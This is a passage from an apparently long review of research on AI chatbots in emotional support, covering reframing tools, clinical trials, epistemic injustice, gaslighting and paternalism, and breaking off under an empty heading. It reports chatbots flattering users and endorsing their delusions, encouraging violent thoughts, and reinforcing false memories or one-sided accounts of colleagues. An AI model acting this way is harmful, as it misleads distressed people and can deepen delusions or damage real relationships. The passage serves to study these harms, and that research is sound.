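In the most extreme cases, a user and a chatbot have built a false account of the world together. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. All 19 had shown signs of delusional thinking. One believed that the chatbot was conscious and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

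More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The researchers selected people who had come to harm and didn't score ordinary conversations in the same way, so there is no comparison for that figure. It also doesn't show how common such cases are, or whether the chatbots started the delusions or only encouraged them. But encouragement alone can be dangerous. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

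In the Claude conversations, too, distorted beliefs usually grew as the exchange went on. A typical user began with a suspicion, took Claude's agreement as proof, and returned with a larger suspicion. The same could happen to the speaker in example B without her being deluded. She might first say that her partner is selfish, then that he is a narcissist, and then that he planned the whole relationship to hurt her, basing each new claim partly on the assistant's agreement with the last.

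A model's replies may also change over a long conversation. Moore and colleagues cite a test by Geng and others in which models' answers to questions such as a moral dilemma changed substantially over ten rounds of discussion. The test didn't involve distressed users, but it is a reason for caution about studies that score only a first reply, since an assistant that treats a user's explanation as an open question at first may stop doing so later.

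## Can an AI system help people revise a harmful explanation?

If an AI can make people surer of an explanation by agreeing with it, it might also help them give one up by asking questions. Several research teams have built software to do this, and most people who finish a session report feeling somewhat better. But the researchers have mostly compared these tools with no help at all, so their results don't show whether the questioning itself helps or whether people would gain as much from a sympathetic listener.

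### Choosing a kinder thought from a list

The largest early studies came from Ashish Sharma's group at the University of Washington (a different Sharma from the one who studied Claude's conversations). The group put a tool on the website of Mental Health America, which offers screening tests and self-help. It ran on GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, describe its five steps, which the student in example A might have gone through like this:

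1. She writes down the thought, "I'm stupid and always will be."
2. She describes what prompted it, which was the failed exam.
3. She names the emotion and rates its strength from 1 to 10.
4. The software lists "thinking traps", or common distortions, that her thought may contain. It might suggest overgeneralising. She picks whatever seems to fit.
5. The software offers three alternative thoughts. She chooses one or writes her own, and can ask for versions that are more practical, more comforting or closer to her situation.

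The fourth step assumes that the thought is distorted. The man in example D would also have had to look for a distortion, even though his belief about his employer is true.

Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, had already tested which alternatives people prefer. They showed each of 2,067 visitors several reframes of the visitor's own thought that differed in one quality. The table shows how often people chose the reframe with the most or the least of that quality, with invented examples for the student.

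| Quality | A reframe with a lot of it | Chose the most | Chose the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | "It's okay to feel crushed by this result" | 39.7% | 25.5% |
| Specificity | "Failing one maths exam doesn't make me stupid" | 39.2% | 27.4% |
| Positivity | "I'll pass every exam from now on" | 29.6% | 38.3% |

People who already feel bad may find a very cheerful thought hard to believe, which would fit the earlier finding that people with low self-esteem resist a friend's positive reframing. Reframes that addressed a thinking trap were rated only slightly more helpful than those that didn't (3.39 versus 3.19 out of 5).

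In the larger study, 43,347 people agreed to take part and 64% of them dropped out before the final survey. Among 1,922 people who finished and rated their emotion before and after, 68% felt it less strongly, 25% noticed no change and 8% felt worse. Intensity fell by an average of 1.9 points on the ten-point scale. The study had no untreated group, so writing the thought down may have produced some of this relief on its own. People who weren't getting any relief may also have been the most likely to drop out.

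Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the tool. Adding definitions and examples of the thinking traps made no detectable difference. When people could ask for further kinds of suggestion, the intensity of their emotion fell by 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 for those who couldn't. One kind they could ask for was a thought that made them feel "more supported and validated", so some of the extra benefit may have come from comfort.

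The tool worked less well for hopeless thoughts such as "I will never be better". Emotion fell by only 1.1 points among the 70 people with such thoughts. This is discouraging for example A, because the student's "always will be" is a similar thought. In the earlier study of human therapists, questioning seemed to help pessimistic clients most, but those therapists had weeks to explore a belief, while the tool offered a few ready-made sentences.

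Some of the software's suggestions repeated the insult they should have softened. For example, it suggested replacing "I'm a failure" with "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best." Users flagged 301 of 46,593 suggestions as inappropriate, including a few dozen that repeated the insult.

### A chatbot that looks for a harmful belief

Newer tools hold a conversation. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested an app called overit, which talks to people about a breakup for about 20 minutes. It first asks what happened, then looks for a belief such as "I'll never find love again" and asks about the evidence for and against it. It then raises "what if" questions and other explanations for events, and finally asks how the person's thinking has changed.

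The app uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers expected that a model told both to comfort and to challenge people would end up comforting them. They therefore had the model write the replies and, as a separate job, check whether the conversation had identified a harmful belief, challenged it and considered an alternative. The conversation couldn't pass the second stage until the model had found a harmful belief. This keeps the model from merely agreeing, but it could also lead it to find a harmful belief in someone who is simply sad.

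Menzel and colleagues randomly assigned 254 American and British adults to use the chatbot or only fill in questionnaires. A week later, about a third of each group had dropped out. Among those who remained, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group (from an average of about 36) and by 3.7 points in the other group. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points. The chatbot may therefore have sped up a recovery that was already happening.

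This trial is the best evidence so far that an AI conversation built around questioning can relieve distress. But the comparison group had nobody to talk to, and only the chatbot group saw their distress scores. Menzel and colleagues call for a comparison with a chatbot that offers support without challenging beliefs. The participants' relationships had ended an average of 18 months earlier, so the trial provides little evidence about the first days after a breakup.

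The trial also did not test whether people's new explanations were more accurate than their old ones. One participant who had been taking the blame concluded that someone they trusted had failed them. Another concluded that they had closed themselves off and were sabotaging themselves. Both may be right, but the chatbot had heard only one side of each relationship.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

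A tool can also leave the reinterpreting entirely to the user. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that asked 100 employees of a large American technology company 11 questions each about a stressful situation at work. The chatbot could acknowledge answers and ask for detail, but its instructions prohibited it from giving advice or ready-made reframes.

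Average stress fell from 3.4 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers couldn't count the people who gave up partway. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) reports a similar short-term change from AI reframing. Negative feelings fell for 61% of participants, and they fell by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale across the whole group.

Questions can still steer people. One of the 11 asked whether the event justified the intensity of the user's thoughts and feelings, and another asked what new perspectives would let them see their challenges as opportunities. To answer the second question, the man in example D would have to explain how discrimination might be an opportunity. One real participant began by describing colleagues who gave no support, and later wondered whether burnout was causing the anger and anxiety. That may have been an insight, or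 the questions may have drawn attention away from the colleagues.

### Therabot and other whole programmes

The best-known trial of an AI therapist tested much more than reframing. It tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built from established psychotherapies. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The figure of 106 people in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) covers only those who received the chatbot.

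Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Menzel and colleagues report that depressive symptoms fell 39% over four weeks. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, and Therabot's users got attention, sympathy and advice as well as any questioning. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists the researchers' explanations for its success: it drew on proven therapies, was available at any hour and could talk freely. None of these is specific to changing what people believe about their distress.

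*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.4 standard deviations. Across eight studies, they had no detectable effect on anxiety. These programmes usually do several things at once, so here too it is hard to tell how much revising thoughts helps. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes the first trial of Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, which taught students about their symptoms, helped them revise their thoughts and encouraged rewarding activities. In Jacobson's trial with human therapists, the activities alone worked as well as the full treatment, so they could account for much of these chatbots' benefit.

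Some programmes also supply their own explanations. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) counted the techniques one such chatbot used with real users, and found that the chatbot typically pointed out a pattern in about 40% of conversation segments. In one example, the chatbot tells the user that other people's helplessness makes the user feel like a burden, and adds, "It's a cycle." This explanation is a causal theory, and the user may find it as hard to check as their original one.

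### How well AI systems ask

Language models can produce the kind of question a cognitive therapist might ask. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), mental health professionals read conversations between a chatbot and 19 users and praised the chatbot's Socratic questions. Five other professionals had helped design the chatbot, and the study excluded anyone in severe distress. The professionals' praise also doesn't show that the questions helped the users.

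In the trials, users of overit complained that its replies were long and that it put several questions in one message, which makes it hard to think about any of them. Some found its directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. One user of the workplace chatbot, by contrast, noted "Lots of validation" and thought it might have been better if the chatbot had challenged them.

A therapist also learns about a client over time and chooses when to return to a subject. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain with conditions such as depression and anxiety who used general assistants for support. One said that a therapist can ask about something again when the time is right, but ChatGPT can't. Another complained that it went in "kind of blind", without the questionnaire a professional would start with.

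These tools mostly borrow from cognitive therapy, so we can't infer much from their results about how well an AI could use motivational interviewing. Models that are quick to give advice, like the chatbots in Scholich's comparison, would first have to avoid the "righting reflex", the tendency to rush to fix a person's problem.

### What users say about being challenged

Some people who use general assistants for support want them to disagree much more. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 such users in the United States over six months. Several complained about "glazing", their word for flattery, and many had written standing instructions against it. One wished the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more". Another compared constantly having to correct it to pulling on a leash. The researchers note that people find it hardest to keep correcting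 the chatbot when they are most distressed.

Questions did not help everyone either. One participant said that the chatbot's continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist resolved what the chatbot had amplified. Another said the chatbot encouraged her to dissect every conversation when she could have moved on. An assistant that keeps asking questions instead of agreeing could therefore encourage rumination.

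Purohit and Heuer's interviewees particularly valued not being judged. One man felt able to tell ChatGPT things he had held back from his therapist. He also liked how it dissected his thoughts. Purohit and Heuer worry that endless dissection could entangle people further in their thoughts, but they inferred this themselves, and the interviewees mostly described the analysis as helpful. Another man liked being able to reject the chatbot's advice and ask for something else. This protects him from a bad suggestion, but it also lets him keep asking until he hears the explanation he prefers.

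Students seem to want warmth more than instruction. Many of the 148 undergraduates surveyed in *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like or ordinary chatbot than with one that acted as a coach. But people's preferences are a poor guide to what benefits them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that an agreeable AI kept making people feel good over three weeks but did not make them humbler about their opinions.

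The interview studies are small and recruited people who were already using chatbots for support, so they would not include someone who felt judged by a chatbot's first question and never came back.

### People who chose to be questioned

Users of Sharma's tool had chosen it on a mental health website, and the researchers had told them that an AI would suggest new ways of thinking. Most users of a general assistant haven't agreed to anything like that. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people discuss their mental health with chatbots they use for writing and everyday questions, without first choosing a mental health tool. One of Vecchione's participants didn't notice that her use was becoming personal until a conversation upset her.

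Consent may affect whether questioning someone's explanation helps, as well as whether it is ethical. Someone who has asked for another way of seeing a breakup expects one, while someone who only wanted to vent may take the same question as a dismissal. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for 28 days about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, and reached the conclusion in the title. The study did not vary whether ChatGPT questioned people, but it gives some reason to doubt that what helps people who choose it will help everyone.

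### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigns people in distress to an assistant that validates their feelings or to one that also questions their explanation. A few trials have compared chatbots, but none of them isolates the effect of questioning a person's explanation. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, studied 185 adults. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a small pilot with Afghan women, and *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial of Woebot with 160 people.

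| Trial | What the groups received | What a difference between them could show |
|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | A solution-focused chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only | Whether a therapy chatbot beats an ordinary one |
| Afghan pilot | GPT-4, a supportive-listener chatbot or a waiting list | Whether a supportive listener beats ordinary GPT-4 |
| Woebot trial | AI-generated or scripted elements in the same programme | Whether generated replies change the experience |
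| Menzel and colleagues | A belief-challenging chatbot or questionnaires only | Whether such a conversation beats none |

A trial that could settle the matter would recruit people who had come to a general assistant to talk about a trouble, and who had explained its cause without asking for another view. They would agree to take part in a study of different reply styles. The same model would then answer them in one of three ways:

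1. It accepts the feeling and leaves the cause alone.
2. It accepts the feeling and asks open questions about what happened.
3. It accepts the feeling and offers another possible explanation.

Replies in all three groups should be equally warm and about equally long. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of questioning from the effects of warmth or effort. Raters who didn't know which group each reply came from would have to check that the replies differed between groups. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) offers a coding scheme that could help, because it separates reappraisal from validation and advice. The assistant would have to drop its assigned style whenever someone seemed to be in danger.

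The differences would probably be smaller than in the overit trial, because people in every group would have somebody to talk to. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to finish the trial. If a third dropped out, each group would have to start with nearly 600. Researchers should count the people who left, because closing the chat window may be the clearest sign that a question hurt someone.

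The researchers should also sort people's explanations before the conversations begin. Questioning might help people who blame themselves, as in example A, and harm people who are describing a real injustice, as in example D, and the two effects could cancel out in an overall average. The researchers should track people's distress for several months and ask what they did next, such as resitting an exam, leaving a partner or making a complaint.

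Accuracy would be the hardest thing to measure. For a failed exam, researchers could look at earlier marks and hours of revision. For an ordinary quarrel, they could ask the other person separately, with both people's permission. For discrimination, they might compare the user's account with letters or a tribunal's findings. Without such a check, researchers would count it as a success if an assistant made the man in example D feel better by persuading him that his employer was fair.

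## Does an assistant know enough to doubt the user?

An assistant often knows enough to doubt a user's conclusion, but seldom enough to doubt their account of what somebody else did. It has been trained on a vast amount of writing about depression and marriage, but all it knows about a particular marriage is what one spouse has typed. That is too little to confidently agree or disagree with the account.

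### What the assistant has to go on

Suppose the speaker in example B has written three paragraphs about her partner. The table lists the information an assistant has and lacks when it replies.

| | Kind of evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Has | Her message | It contains only what she noticed, remembered and chose to mention |
| Has | General knowledge | It concerns people in her situation, not her |
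| May have | Earlier chats | They show whether her story has changed, but come from the same person |
| Lacks | Her partner's side | He might admit what she describes, deny it or explain it |
| Lacks | Observation | A friend who has had dinner with them has seen how he talks to her |
| Lacks | Records | Bank statements or text messages could confirm part of her story |
| Lacks | Consequences | It rarely finds out whether its last guess was right |

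Earlier chats can look like extra evidence when they aren't. If the assistant called a user's partner selfish on Monday and the user repeats the word on Friday, she may only be repeating the assistant's opinion. A therapist who guesses wrong may hear about it the following week, but an assistant may never find out if the user doesn't come back.

Users can fill some of these gaps. If the man in example D pastes in his manager's emails, the assistant can read them instead of relying on his memory, although he still chose which ones to show.

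### What usually happens and what happened here

An assistant may know what often makes people miserable, but it can infer much less from this about what made a particular user miserable. Even if most cases have the same cause, the assistant still has to learn about the user's own circumstances.

General knowledge helps more when the user's claim is also general. An assistant needs no private facts to doubt that a chemical cause makes a person's efforts useless, as in example C, or that one failed exam proves someone is permanently stupid, as in example A. But examples B and D are about what a particular partner and a particular employer did.

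In those cases, general knowledge is more useful for choosing questions. For instance, controlling partners often control money, so an assistant can ask the speaker in example B whether she has access to her own. The general pattern doesn't show that her partner is controlling.

### A calculation for example B

An invented calculation shows how the assistant's uncertainty affects what it should say. None of these figures comes from research.

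Suppose that 100 people are miserable in relationships like hers, and that the partner's behaviour is the main cause for 40 of them. This starting probability of 40% is called a prior. Suppose also that 60% of those 40 people would write a message like hers, and so would 40% of the other 60, because unhappy people sometimes blame a partner who isn't the main cause. Then 24 people in each group would write such a message, so her explanation has a 50% chance of being right.

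Her message is 1.5 times as likely if her explanation is true as if it is false (60% ÷ 40%). Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the same answer, even odds: (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 1.5 = 1.

The assistant also has to consider how much harm each reply could do. The next table compares the harm from two replies with the harm from endorsing her explanation, in arbitrary units.

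| Reply | If her explanation is false | If it is true | Expected result at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict her | Saves 4 | Costs 6 | (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 6) = −1 |
| Ask an open question | Saves 2 | Costs 1 | (0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = +0.5 |

Contradicting a true explanation does the most harm because a user might then stay with someone who is hurting her. Asking a question does only a little harm, because she may hear doubt in it, so on this comparison the assistant should ask.

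Other figures give other answers:

| What changes | Chance she is right | Contradict | Ask | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −1.0 | +0.5 | Ask |
| The prior is 20% | 27% | +1.3 | +1.2 | Contradict, barely |
| The prior is 70% | 78% | −3.8 | −0.3 | Endorse |
| Her message is much stronger evidence (a ratio of 6) | 80% | −4.0 | −0.4 | Endorse |
| Contradicting a true explanation costs 20 | 50% | −8.0 | +0.5 | Ask |
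| A question costs 3 if she is right | 50% | −1.0 | −0.5 | Endorse |

With the original harms, contradicting is the best reply only if her explanation has less than a 29% chance of being true. Asking is best between 29% and 67%, and endorsing is best above 67%. If her partner may be dangerous, so that the harm of wrongly contradicting her is 20, contradicting is worse than even endorsing unless the chance is below 17%. An assistant that has read three paragraphs will rarely have reason to put the chance that low.

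The last row could describe someone whose relatives and doctors have already disbelieved them. A question that would barely bother another user might hurt this person so much that it would be better not to ask.

The calculation omits a fourth reply, which is to accept her feeling without commenting on the cause. Where the table favours endorsing, this reply might do better. The calculation also undervalues questions, because it leaves out what the assistant learns from the answer. If she replies that her partner took her bank card, and that answer is four times as likely if he is the main cause as if he isn't, the chance that she is right rises from 50% to 80%.

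The example also treats her explanation as either true or false, when her partner may be one cause among several. Nobody has measured these harms, so an assistant couldn't work out the right reply this way. But the example does show that an assistant has poor grounds for contradicting someone when it is as likely to be wrong about them as right.

### Disbelieving people because of who they are

An assistant's prior that someone's account is true should come from evidence. If the assistant lowers it because of a prejudice about women, or about people with a psychiatric diagnosis, it may commit testimonial injustice, a term the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge suspects that Tom Ripley murdered her fiancé. She is right, but the fiancé's father tells her, "Marge,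 there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker allows that he may mean well and may not realise that he is using her sex to silence her.

Fricker says that listeners should give a speaker as much credit as the evidence supports, not that they must believe everyone. She also distinguishes injustice from honest error. In one of her cases, a philosopher looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. When he criticizes a theory in ethics, the philosopher gives his opinion little weight, not knowing that he is an ethicist too. Fricker treats this as a mistake that doesn't wrong him.

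So an assistant that doubts the man in example D because he has given few details may be mistaken without being unjust. Doubting him because of his race or religion would be much worse, but he can't tell from a single reply why the assistant doubted him. A developer could find out by changing only the speaker's race, sex or diagnosis in thousands of messages and comparing how often the assistant expresses doubt.

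It isn't obvious that software can be prejudiced in Fricker's sense. She thinks stereotypes can affect people who don't consciously believe them, and they could affect a model trained on human writing in the same way. But she also thinks testimonial injustice requires something ethically bad in the listener's judgement, and philosophers could reasonably deny that a model's output is such a judgement, even though the user gets too little credit either way.

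Believing someone too readily can also harm them. Fricker imagines a member of a ruling elite whose listeners have overrated his opinions all his life, until he becomes dogmatic and ignores criticism. She argues that this may wrong him cumulatively, even though no single instance does. An assistant that endorses every explanation a user offers might gradually have a similar effect.

In *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Carel and Kidd (2014) apply Fricker's idea to patients and argue that people often presume the ill to be confused or too emotional to be reliable. One patient they quote asked a professor whether long-term low oxygen could explain a rapidly worsening memory. The professor laughed and said he sometimes forgot his own wife's name, and the patient never got a proper answer.

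Disbelief can also make a patient seem less believable. Carel and Kidd describe how people whom doctors have ignored begin to doubt themselves and speak more emotionally, which confirms the doctors' low opinion of them. Similarly, a woman who has told four people about her partner without being believed may write to an assistant in capitals and keep using "always" and "never", and the assistant may treat her style as a sign of distorted thinking.

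But Carel and Kidd also give an example of doctors believing too much. Some people with Munchausen syndrome fake symptoms or make themselves ill, and doctors normally believe them at first because few healthy people seek treatment. Carel and Kidd answer that we should recognise what each side is in a position to know. A doctor has good reason to trust her own reading of a scan over the patient's because she is trained to read scans, but she can't learn from her training how much a treatment hurts or whether the patient should die at home.

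### The psychiatrists' reply

Some psychiatrists think this criticism goes too far. *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* (Kious, Lewis and Kim, 2023) describes a depressed patient in an emergency department who denies having attempted suicide, although his blood contains a nearly toxic amount of acetaminophen (paracetamol) and there are marks around his neck. He could die if the psychiatrist took him at his word.

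Kious and colleagues make three main arguments. A patient's race or sex doesn't affect how reliable they are, but a psychiatric illness sometimes does. Critics rely on a handful of cases without showing that these are typical. And where psychiatrists in those cases did behave badly, they were already violating ordinary standards of good care. Kious and colleagues also fear that psychiatrists who worry about appearing unjust will pretend to believe everything they hear.

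The psychiatrist Awais Aftab disagreed in a reply whose title calls epistemic justice "an essential component of good psychiatric care" (Aftab, 2023). The second argument is also weaker than it looks. Kious and colleagues admit it is hard to know what psychiatrists do in private with patients, and they haven't shown that unjust disbelief is rare, even if critics haven't shown that it is common.

The case of the suicidal patient shows that a caring listener must sometimes doubt. But the psychiatrists doubted him because of a blood test and visible marks. They also describe what they would do if a man said he was Elon Musk's son. They would probably disbelieve him at first, then interview him several times, contact his relatives, read his records and call his previous doctors. If he were telling the truth, they would probably find out.

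An assistant can ask more questions, but it usually can't do the rest of a psychiatrist's investigation. A psychiatrist's early doubt leads to an investigation that can correct it, while an assistant's doubt may be the last thing the user hears on the subject. So the psychiatrists' defence of doubt only partly applies to assistants. It supports treating an explanation as unproven and trying to learn more, but gives an assistant little support for telling someone they are wrong about their own life.

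Kious and colleagues guess that most psychiatrists avoid directly challenging even a delusion, and instead explore and validate the patient's feelings about it without agreeing that it is true. An assistant can do the same without a blood test to check the user's explanation.

### Gaslighting

People now use "gaslighting" for almost any unwelcome contradiction. The word comes from *Gas Light*, a 1938 play in which a husband makes his wife doubt her own mind. The philosopher Kate Abramson (not the psychologist who studied learned helplessness) gave an influential definition in 2014. A gaslighter tries, consciously or not, to make someone feel that her reactions, memories or beliefs have no basis at all, and this almost always involves many incidents over a long time (quoted in Philosophy News, 2022).

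Abramson distinguishes gaslighting from dismissal. A man who dismisses a woman doesn't take her seriously, while a gaslighter tries to stop her taking herself seriously. On this definition, one mistaken doubt from an assistant isn't gaslighting, and neither is a series of them if the assistant isn't trying to do that.

Other philosophers think people can gaslight someone without trying to. *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence* (Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a case of Abramson's that closely resembles example D. A graduate student told her peers that people ignored her because she was a woman. They asked for examples, then went through each one and explained why she had misread it or overreacted. Kirk-Giannini thinks they gaslit her even if they argued only because they enjoyed it. An assistant would be doing much the same thing if it took the man in example D through the evidence against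 each of his examples, perhaps believing this was good cognitive therapy.

On Kirk-Giannini's account, roughly, one person gaslights another by telling her something that meets these conditions:

1. If it were true, she would have good reason to think herself incompetent in some respect.
2. The speaker doesn't know that it is true, or that she is incompetent.
3. She gives the speaker's word significant weight.

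Ordinary disagreement usually doesn't meet the first condition. A competent person can misread a cryptic smile, so hearing that she has misread one gives her no reason to distrust herself. But a person with normal sight doesn't mistake a yellow vase for a blue one in good light, so insisting that she has casts doubt on her eyesight or her sanity.

This suggests a distinction in example D between questioning the man's interpretation of an event and questioning whether it happened. Suppose he says his manager smiled oddly when she refused him a promotion. An assistant could mention another possible reason for the smile without making him doubt his mind. Suppose instead he says he heard her insult his religion. "She probably didn't say that" would question his hearing or his memory, even though the assistant wasn't there. "You tend to see discrimination everywhere" would be worse, because it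 questions his judgement in general.

In *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, Stark (2019) calls a related tactic displacement. In her example, Robin complains that her friend Norm is always late, and he replies that she is too sensitive, which changes the subject from his lateness to her character. An assistant could do this without any motive by telling the man in example D that he is "catastrophising" before asking what his manager did. Stark holds that people whose disagreement is reasonable respond to evidence, so an assistant can reduce the risk by changing its mind when the man gives it some.

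An assistant that wrongly doubts real abuse or discrimination could do the same kind of harm as a human gaslighter, though perhaps less of it. In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini locates the harm in the victim's loss of trust in her own judgement, which doesn't depend on what anyone intended. But he also points out that the wife in the play *Gas Light* must either doubt her mind or conclude that her husband is untrustworthy, which would probably end the marriage. A user who decides that a chatbot is wrong has less to lose, because she can stop using it.

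So one mistaken doubt from an assistant should usually do less harm. It might do far more harm to a woman whose partner already tells her she imagines things, because an apparently neutral outsider would be agreeing with him. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that assistants can make people feel this way. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. One user reported trying to correct ChatGPT's factual mistakes, only for it to twist the user's words and repeatedly send links to a mental health crisis line. The researchers had searched for posts about flattery and similar problems and couldn't check the stories, so they can't say how often this happens.

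Believing every user wouldn't solve the problem, because abusers use assistants too. In *Moral Gaslighting*, Manne (2023) describes the con artist John Meehan, who threatened his wife Debra when she left him and accused her of stealing from him and hitting him. He later won her back by praising her as forgiving, so that distrusting him would have made her feel like a bad wife. Manne imagines him going further and telling Debra that she doubted him out of prejudice against convicts. If a man like that told an assistant that he was miserable because his wife was cold and paranoid, an assistant that believed every user would take his side.

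### Causes that come from the helper

A helper can also give someone a false explanation. In the 1980s and 1990s, some American therapists thought that depression, eating disorders and other troubles often came from childhood sexual abuse that the patient had forgotten. They used hypnosis and guided imagination to try to recover these memories. In 1992 a church counsellor in Missouri helped a young woman, Beth Rutherford, to "remember" that her father, a clergyman, had raped her for years and that she had been pregnant twice. He had to resign. A medical examination later showed that she had never been pregnant and was still a virgin. She sued and settled for $1 million in 1996.

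Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) showed that suggestion alone can produce a false memory. They gave 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhood. Relatives supplied three, and the researchers invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall. Seven people said they remembered the invented event, at least in part. Being lost in a mall is much less terrible than being raped by a parent, so the experiment doesn't show how easily therapists could suggest abuse.

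Some people probably do forget real abuse. Linda Meyer Williams (1994) interviewed 129 women whose childhood sexual abuse hospital staff had recorded about 17 years earlier, and 38% didn't mention that abuse in the interview. Some may have chosen not to, but others had probably forgotten. A helper who insisted that every recovered memory was false would therefore have wronged some patients.

Chatbots can plant false memories too. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Samantha Chan, Loftus and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions from a chatbot, including five that assumed something false, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. The chatbot then confirmed their mistaken answers and elaborated on them. The chatbot group formed more than three times as many false memories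 as people who got no such questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. They had just as many false memories a week later.

The researchers designed this chatbot to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary assistants mislead people. But the comparison with the survey suggests that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen an error that began with a leading question.

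An assistant can also supply a false cause without changing anyone's memories. The students who took the fake test for a chemical imbalance remembered their own depression, but many accepted a false explanation of its cause. Noshin and Sultana quote a Reddit user who had asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT said the colleague had been disrespectful and praised the user's bravery. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things, and that following the advice would have turned an imaginary conflict into a real one. Another user they quote wanted help writing an email dismissing a colleague, and ChatGPT portrayed the colleague as a villain.

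Yet a helper who never names a cause can also fail people. Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people struggle to make sense of their experience because their society has no concept for it. Her example, as Carel and Kidd explain, is sexual harassment before it had a name. The speaker in example B may call her partner a narcissist only because she has never heard of coercive control, a pattern in which one partner dominates the other through threats, isolation or control of money.

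An assistant can lower the risk of inventing that pattern by asking about events before naming it. The question "What happens when you disagree with him?" suggests little that she could simply repeat. If she then writes, unprompted, that he takes her bank card and checks her phone, the assistant can explain coercive control and ask whether the description fits.

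## Is it paternalistic to question an explanation unasked?

An assistant could have good grounds for doubting a user's explanation and still not be entitled to raise the doubt. The speaker in example B didn't ask whether her partner is a narcissist. If the assistant tries to get her to reconsider for her own good, she might reply that what she thinks about her own relationship is up to her. On the usual definitions, a single sincere question is rarely paternalistic, but repeatedly offering good reasons can be, and so can saying nothing.

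### Does a question interfere with anyone?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will be good for the other.

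Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. Threats and lies clearly meet it, and so does withholding information that someone has a right to. Asking "What was the exam like?" doesn't seem to meet it, because the student in example A can answer, ignore the question or change the subject, and she still has all the options she had before. Cholbi (2016) points out that John Stuart Mill, the best-known critic of paternalism, objected to compelling people for their own good but allowed reasoning, persuading and even entreating.

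But a reply that leaves every option open can still be paternalistic. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges "libertarian paternalism" because they steer people's choices without removing any options, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. Sunstein counts information about what similar people do as a nudge, so the survey results that Wilson and Linville showed to worried first-year students would qualify. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly than Dworkin does, so that interfering with someone's decision-making is enough. A leading question, such as "Could it be that you just didn't revise enough?", might do that.

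The purpose of a question also matters, because of the third condition. Asking about the exam to find out what happened isn't paternalistic, but asking the same question as the first step in a plan to change the student's mind for her own good could be. Software may not have beliefs or motives, but the people who train an assistant to ask such questions have reasons for doing so, and the definition can apply to them.

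### Reasons that crowd out a person's own thinking

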